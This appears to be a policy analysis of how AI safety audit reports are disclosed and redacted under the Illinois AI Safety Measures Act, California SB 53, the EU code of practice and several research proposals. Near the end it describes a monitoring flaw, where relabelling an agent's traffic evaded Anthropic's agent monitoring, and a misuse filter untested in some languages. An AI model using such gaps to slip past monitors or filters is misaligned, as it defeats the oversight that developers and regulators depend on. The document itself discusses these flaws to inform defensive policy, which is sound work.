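The findings in the study were already public, so the results count against the idea that publication alone makes developers respond visibly. They do not show that publication has no effect, because the study had no comparable set of confidential findings. Developers might respond to confidential findings even less often, or more often if staff can discuss a fault without fear of bad publicity. Many of the reports also came from academics and institutes that had no agreement with the developer. A company that has invited an assessor and must answer its questions may behave differently.

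The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal procedures for response, repair, verification and follow-up could make developers' responses more consistent. An assessor can adopt a small part of this without waiting for a law by giving each exception a line for the developer's reply and a date for checking it. In the bank's copy, the entry on the misuse filter might read: "The developer says it will test both languages by 1 March. We will inspect the records and publish the result."

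## Laws and proposals on who should see which version

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already passed similar AI safety laws, but only Illinois requires an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

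Until now, developers and assessors have mostly negotiated in private over who may read a report and who may redact it. Illinois law now settles both questions, but it lets the developer redact the report and gives state officials the same redacted copy as everyone else. Several groups of researchers have proposed other arrangements, most of which would give different versions to different readers.

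### What the Illinois auditor must report

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's section on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes materially to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. That section requires the company to publish a framework for managing such risks, follow it, and publish a transparency report with each new model. The framework must address ten subjects listed in the Act, but the company decides what to promise on each. The audit is therefore mostly a compliance review in Homewood and colleagues' sense, and a company that promises little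 will find it easier to pass.

The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including how it appoints and empowers the senior staff responsible
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed
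- the people who did the work, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages such conflicts
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

A report with these contents would give readers far more information than a certificate, but could be less detailed than a control-by-control report, because the Act does not require the auditor to list each control with its test and result. The Act also does not require the auditor to state a level of assurance, though auditors may do so anyway because audits must follow generally accepted auditing standards.

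The word "material" could also allow auditors to leave findings out. In the bank example, the assessor considered the two untested languages immaterial, so an Illinois auditor who agreed would not have to report them as a deviation. They might still appear in the assessment of internal controls, but DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the Act does not define "internal controls" beyond mentioning senior staff, so auditors could reasonably write anything from two pages to two hundred.

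### Who makes the redactions

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted version of the report on its website. It must also send the redacted report to the state's Attorney General and its emergency management agency. The Illinois General Assembly did not require the auditor to write the summary, so the developer can write it. A developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance risks a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith.

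The Act allows only redactions that are "necessary" to protect the developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The published version must describe the character and justification of each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy permits. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years.

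How useful these descriptions are will depend on how specific they have to be. Suppose the auditor had considered the language gap material, and the developer removed the words "Polish and Vietnamese" from the public copy. It could explain the gap in either of these invented notes:

- "We removed the names of two languages because they would help people evade the filter."
- "We removed this passage to protect public safety."

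With the longer note, the bank knows to ask about languages, and an attacker gets little help. The shorter note could cover a single word or a whole chapter. The Act is unclear on whether the shorter note would be enough when the developer could safely have said more.

State officials are badly placed to enforce the rule because they also receive the redacted report. They can request access to the report, but the developer may make the same redactions to that copy. DLA Piper finds no provision that explicitly entitles any state body to see the full text. The Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to publish a compliant document, but would first have to suspect that something was improperly redacted. The auditor would know if it was, but has no role in the redactions, and the developer may impose confidentiality rules on the auditor.

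The Act nevertheless exempts officials' copies of unredacted audit reports and the auditor's working papers from freedom-of-information requests, so a journalist could not get them from the state. Legislators must have expected officials to obtain some of this material, perhaps through a lawsuit or because a developer volunteers it.

Illinois already plans a confidential channel through which large developers must send the state's emergency management agency summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. The summaries are due every three months by default and are exempt from public requests. If legislators amended the Act to send full audit reports the same way, officials could compare them with the public versions, as European regulators can under the Digital Services Act.

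The Act avoids the worst problem with New York City's hiring audits, where outsiders could not tell which employers had to produce a report. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the agency, which publishes a list of those that have filed. Once audits begin, anyone can compare that list with the reports on developers' websites. A company that never files will be missing from the list, but few companies are this large, and any that failed to file would face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

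### Publication rules in California and the European Union

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Like Illinois's law, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, but it does not require an independent party to check them. The developer decides what to write and what to leave out. Each quarter, state officials receive a summary of the developer's assessments of risk from internal use. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that SB 53 does not specify what a developer should disclose about its internal models.

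The Illinois rules will also benefit readers elsewhere, because AI developers sell the same models across the country. A bank in California will be able to read the Illinois audit report, which also covers the developer's compliance with the Illinois rules on transparency reports. A future federal law could change this, because the Illinois Act lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent. That standard must include independent audits, but the Act does not specifically say that the developer would have to publish the audit reports.

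The European Union distinguishes more clearly between what the regulator and the public see. Developers that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI write a detailed report on each model for the European Commission's AI Office, and the public version is a summary. The full report must describe, for example, how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing other models. The code also requires developers to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, but developers write the report themselves, so the public sees less of an outside assessor's own words than it does in Illinois.

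### Three proposals for dividing up the report

Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone cannot create well-founded trust, because many details about AI safety are legitimately confidential and only experts can interpret them. They propose giving the full report to the developer's board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. Other employees and government bodies would get a lightly redacted version. The developer would publish a summary, and the assessor would attest that the summary is fair.

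The public summary would follow a standard format covering the scope, the level of assurance and the conclusions. In the full report, the assessor would also list what was excluded from the assessment and why, including cases where the developer denied access. The reasoning would be detailed enough for another assessor with the same access to reproduce the key steps. If the developer and the assessor disagreed about a redaction, an arbitrator, or eventually a standards body for the field, would decide.

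Homewood and colleagues describe three levels of disclosure. At the minimum, a developer acknowledges that a review took place. At the second level, it publishes the overall result and shares a summary report privately with large customers, industry bodies and government. At the fullest level, it publishes the summary report and gives the other recipients a more complete one under confidentiality agreements. Each level gives outsiders more assurance than the last but puts the developer's secrets at greater risk, and they leave the choice to the developer.

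Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, want the public to see much more. They write about assessors who work inside a developer's offices with access similar to that of its employees, and weigh four choices:

- **No information:** Developers would be more willing to take part, but would face no public pressure to fix anything.
- **A statement that the assessment happened:** This reveals no secrets, but readers may take it as evidence that the developer's practices were adequate.
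- **A summary report:** Readers get the main findings, but cannot judge the evidence. The developer may also press the assessor to leave out a near miss because it did no harm, even if it revealed a serious weakness.
- **A detailed report:** Readers can separate well-supported conclusions from tentative ones, and other developers can learn from the findings. But the report takes longer to prepare and is more likely to expose a secret.

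Under one proposal, detailed reports would appear at least every quarter, because a developer's models and safeguards change quickly. The developer could redact sensitive information on narrow grounds, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The assessor would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction affects the conclusions. The developer would publish its own response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepts and reasons for rejecting the others.

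They also discuss an "exit clause" that would let a developer block the findings and disclose only the assessment's purpose and dates. More developers might agree to take part on those terms, but the ones with the worst results would have the most reason to use the clause. The final recommendation leaves the clause out and calls for guarantees that developers cannot block publication.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends maximum transparency by default, with enough information for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, for other evaluators to repeat it.

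| Scheme | What the public gets | What deployers get | What officials get | Who redacts | Who settles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | A summary and the redacted report | The same | The same redacted report | The developer | No procedure, though the Attorney General can sue |
| Brundage and colleagues | A summary that the assessor attests is fair | The same | The full report for some regulators, a lightly redacted one for other bodies | Not specified | An arbitrator or, later, a standard-setting body |
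| Charnock and colleagues | A detailed report at least quarterly | The same | The public report, and eventually a fuller account of very serious concerns | The developer, on narrow grounds | No outside body; the assessor keeps editorial control and can publish the disagreement |
| Homewood and colleagues, fullest version | A summary report | A more complete report under a confidentiality agreement | The same as deployers | Not specified | Not specified |

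The arbitrator is the most distinctive part of the plan by Brundage and colleagues. Without one, the side with more power usually wins a dispute over a redaction, and in a voluntary assessment that side is the developer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) concludes that developers control the terms whether they invite assessors in or pay them. An arbitrator would have to see the disputed text, and would have to decide quickly so that a developer couldn't use the procedure to delay an embarrassing report.

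A government licensing body might also settle such disputes. DLA Piper describes a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. A developer could not easily threaten to take its business elsewhere if the same body oversaw every assessor.

### Disclosing the terms of an assessment

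The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI, has written a standard called AEF-1 that applies whichever version a reader receives. It covers the conditions under which the assessor worked, which, according to Brundage and colleagues, include the assessor's identity, the scope of the work, limits on access and restrictions on publication. The assessor must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, such as financial dependence on the developer, and the assessor's payment must not depend on the results.

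For the bank's model, an assessor might meet much of the standard with a short invented statement:

> "The developer paid us a fixed fee, which made up 20% of our income this year. We inspected test records but could not run the misuse filter ourselves. The developer could redact this report but could not delay it."

This statement would not help an attacker, so security is a poor reason to leave it out of even the shortest summary. It also gives readers a reason to trust some favourable conclusions less than others, because an assessor that could not run the filter may have missed faults that a direct test would have found.

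Outsiders have trouble reconstructing these facts. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applies AEF-1 to twelve evaluation projects using public documents. The contracts were not public, so the researchers judged access and independence from visible signs, and they caution that a fact missing from the documents may only have gone unreported. A bank comparing two assessors would have the same difficulty.

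AEF-1 does not specify how many findings the public should see. An assessor could disclose all its terms and then publish only one line of results, though readers would at least know whether the developer had the power to remove the rest.

### Whether anyone can check the summary

A summary can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is accurate. Illinois offers some protection by requiring the developer to publish the redacted report beside the summary. If the summary mentions "substantial compliance" and the report describes four material deviations, any journalist can point out the difference. This protection doesn't extend to anything the developer has redacted.

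Under the plan by Brundage and colleagues, most outsiders would see only the summary and would have to trust the assessor that it is fair. This is better than trusting the developer, since the assessor has a reputation to lose. But the developer may have chosen and paid the assessor, and "fair" could mean little unless it is defined. A summary could reasonably be called fair if it omits nothing that could change a decision by its intended readers. By that test, a summary for the bank would have to mention a gap in language coverage rather than refer only to "minor exceptions".

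Assessors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the PCAOB that could ask a second assessor to repeat an assessment with the same access, and withdraw the credentials of assessors who do bad work. Homewood and colleagues suggest that governments could receive the detailed results and vouch for the reliability of reviews, much as bank regulators examine banks in private. The public would still get only a short assurance, but it would come from a government the developer does not pay to review it. Illinois officials cannot give that assurance about passages they have not seen.

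All these checks depend on the full report being candid, and sharing it with more readers may make it less candid. Charnock and colleagues warn that once a company has shared unredacted reports and other internal records, a court may order it to hand them over. Homewood and colleagues expect some companies to censor themselves if regulators will read the details. A developer's lawyers could therefore press for cautious wording in the private version as well as the public one. If they succeed, an official who compares the two will find no difference and may wrongly conclude that the developer has hidden nothing.

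This is a reason to protect confidential versions from later disclosure, as Illinois does by exempting them from public requests. It is a weaker reason to keep officials from reading them, because a regulator that never sees the full report cannot act on it.

### What deployers would get

Of the three groups, only Homewood and colleagues give deployers their own version. Under the other two groups' approaches, a bank that builds a service on a model would read the same document as a member of the public. DLA Piper considers it an open question whether the public versions of the Illinois reports will affect companies that build products on the audited models.

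One reason for doubt is that the Illinois audit covers catastrophic risk, which is only a small part of what concerns a bank. Two of the three exceptions in the bank example, the late access reviews and the late notices of model changes, could easily fall outside the audit. It would cover the third, the untested languages, if the filter is one of the safeguards against a catastrophic risk such as help with biological weapons. A bank worried about fraud or leaked account details would still need something like a SOC 2 report, which already gives customers more detail than the public SOC 3 version.

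The public documents could still be useful together. In Illinois, a developer's transparency report must list the languages a model supports. If it lists eight, and the redacted audit report shows that the developer tested its filter in six, the bank knows that two were not tested and can ask whether Vietnamese is one of them. An attacker can work this out too, and would then only need to try the filter in each language.

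The Act specifies what a developer must publish but does not forbid giving customers more. The bank could therefore demand the fuller report in its contract. A large bank has the bargaining power to do that, but a small company that buys model access with a credit card does not. A law or an industry standard could give every business customer the right to request the fuller report on the same terms.

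Such a right would need limits, because a developer may have thousands of business customers and an attacker could become one. A report shared with thousands of companies is not very secret, even under confidentiality agreements. A developer could reduce the risk by giving each customer only the findings that affect the features and languages it uses. The bank, which serves customers in Vietnamese, would learn about the gap in that language, but a customer that uses the model only in English would not.

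### Weaknesses that the developer has not yet repaired

An assessor's findings help attackers most before the developer fixes the weaknesses they describe. Charnock and colleagues describe a flaw that METR found when it tested how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool, so anyone could avoid it entirely by changing a single setting to relabel an agent's traffic. Publishing that detail before a repair would have shown attackers how to avoid the monitoring, but after a repair it is a useful warning to other developers.

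Anthropic fixed a different bug, which had left some agents' activity unmonitored, within 24 hours of METR finding it. A 30-day publication deadline causes no difficulty when a repair is that fast. But a filter that works badly in Vietnamese could take months to improve, and the developer would then have good reason at the deadline to redact the finding for public safety.

The Illinois General Assembly did not require developers to restore redacted text once the reason for removing it has passed. If the developer publishes the auditor's report on 31 March without the names of the languages and repairs the filter on 20 May, the names could stay hidden indefinitely, even though they would no longer help an attacker and would show customers exactly what had gone wrong. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues suggest delaying publication of sensitive information about the relationship between a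 developer's internal and public models. Delayed publication would also suit details of repaired weaknesses.

Each security redaction could therefore expire when the assessor confirms the repair or after a fixed limit such as six months, whichever comes first. Without the limit, a developer could keep a weakness secret by never repairing it. If the weakness were still dangerous at the limit, the developer could ask a regulator for more time. In Illinois, this would work only if the regulator could read the redacted passage.

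Deployers need a warning before the developer repairs the weakness, because that is when their own safeguards matter most. The developer could privately tell the bank to add a second filter for Vietnamese, or to delay the service in that language, without describing the requests that get through. This reveals the language to the bank's staff, some of whom may tell others. But if the developer stays silent, the bank may unknowingly launch a service with a weakness the developer knows about.

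The Illinois rules on reporting incidents would not fill this gap. Developers must tell officials about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the definition mostly covers cases where someone has already been harmed. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. A known weakness in a misuse filter is not an incident until someone uses it to cause a catastrophe, so a developer could lawfully choose not to report the weakness to officials and also redact it from their copy of the audit report.

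Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors report serious weaknesses to a senior safety employee, then to the board or another oversight body if the response is inadequate. As the system matures, assessors could also report the worst unresolved cases to a government body, with few redactions. Charnock and colleagues concede that developers may resist this while assessments remain voluntary. Illinois requires an audit, but its protections for people who report dangers to the state cover employees responsible for handling safety incidents and do not mention the outside auditor.
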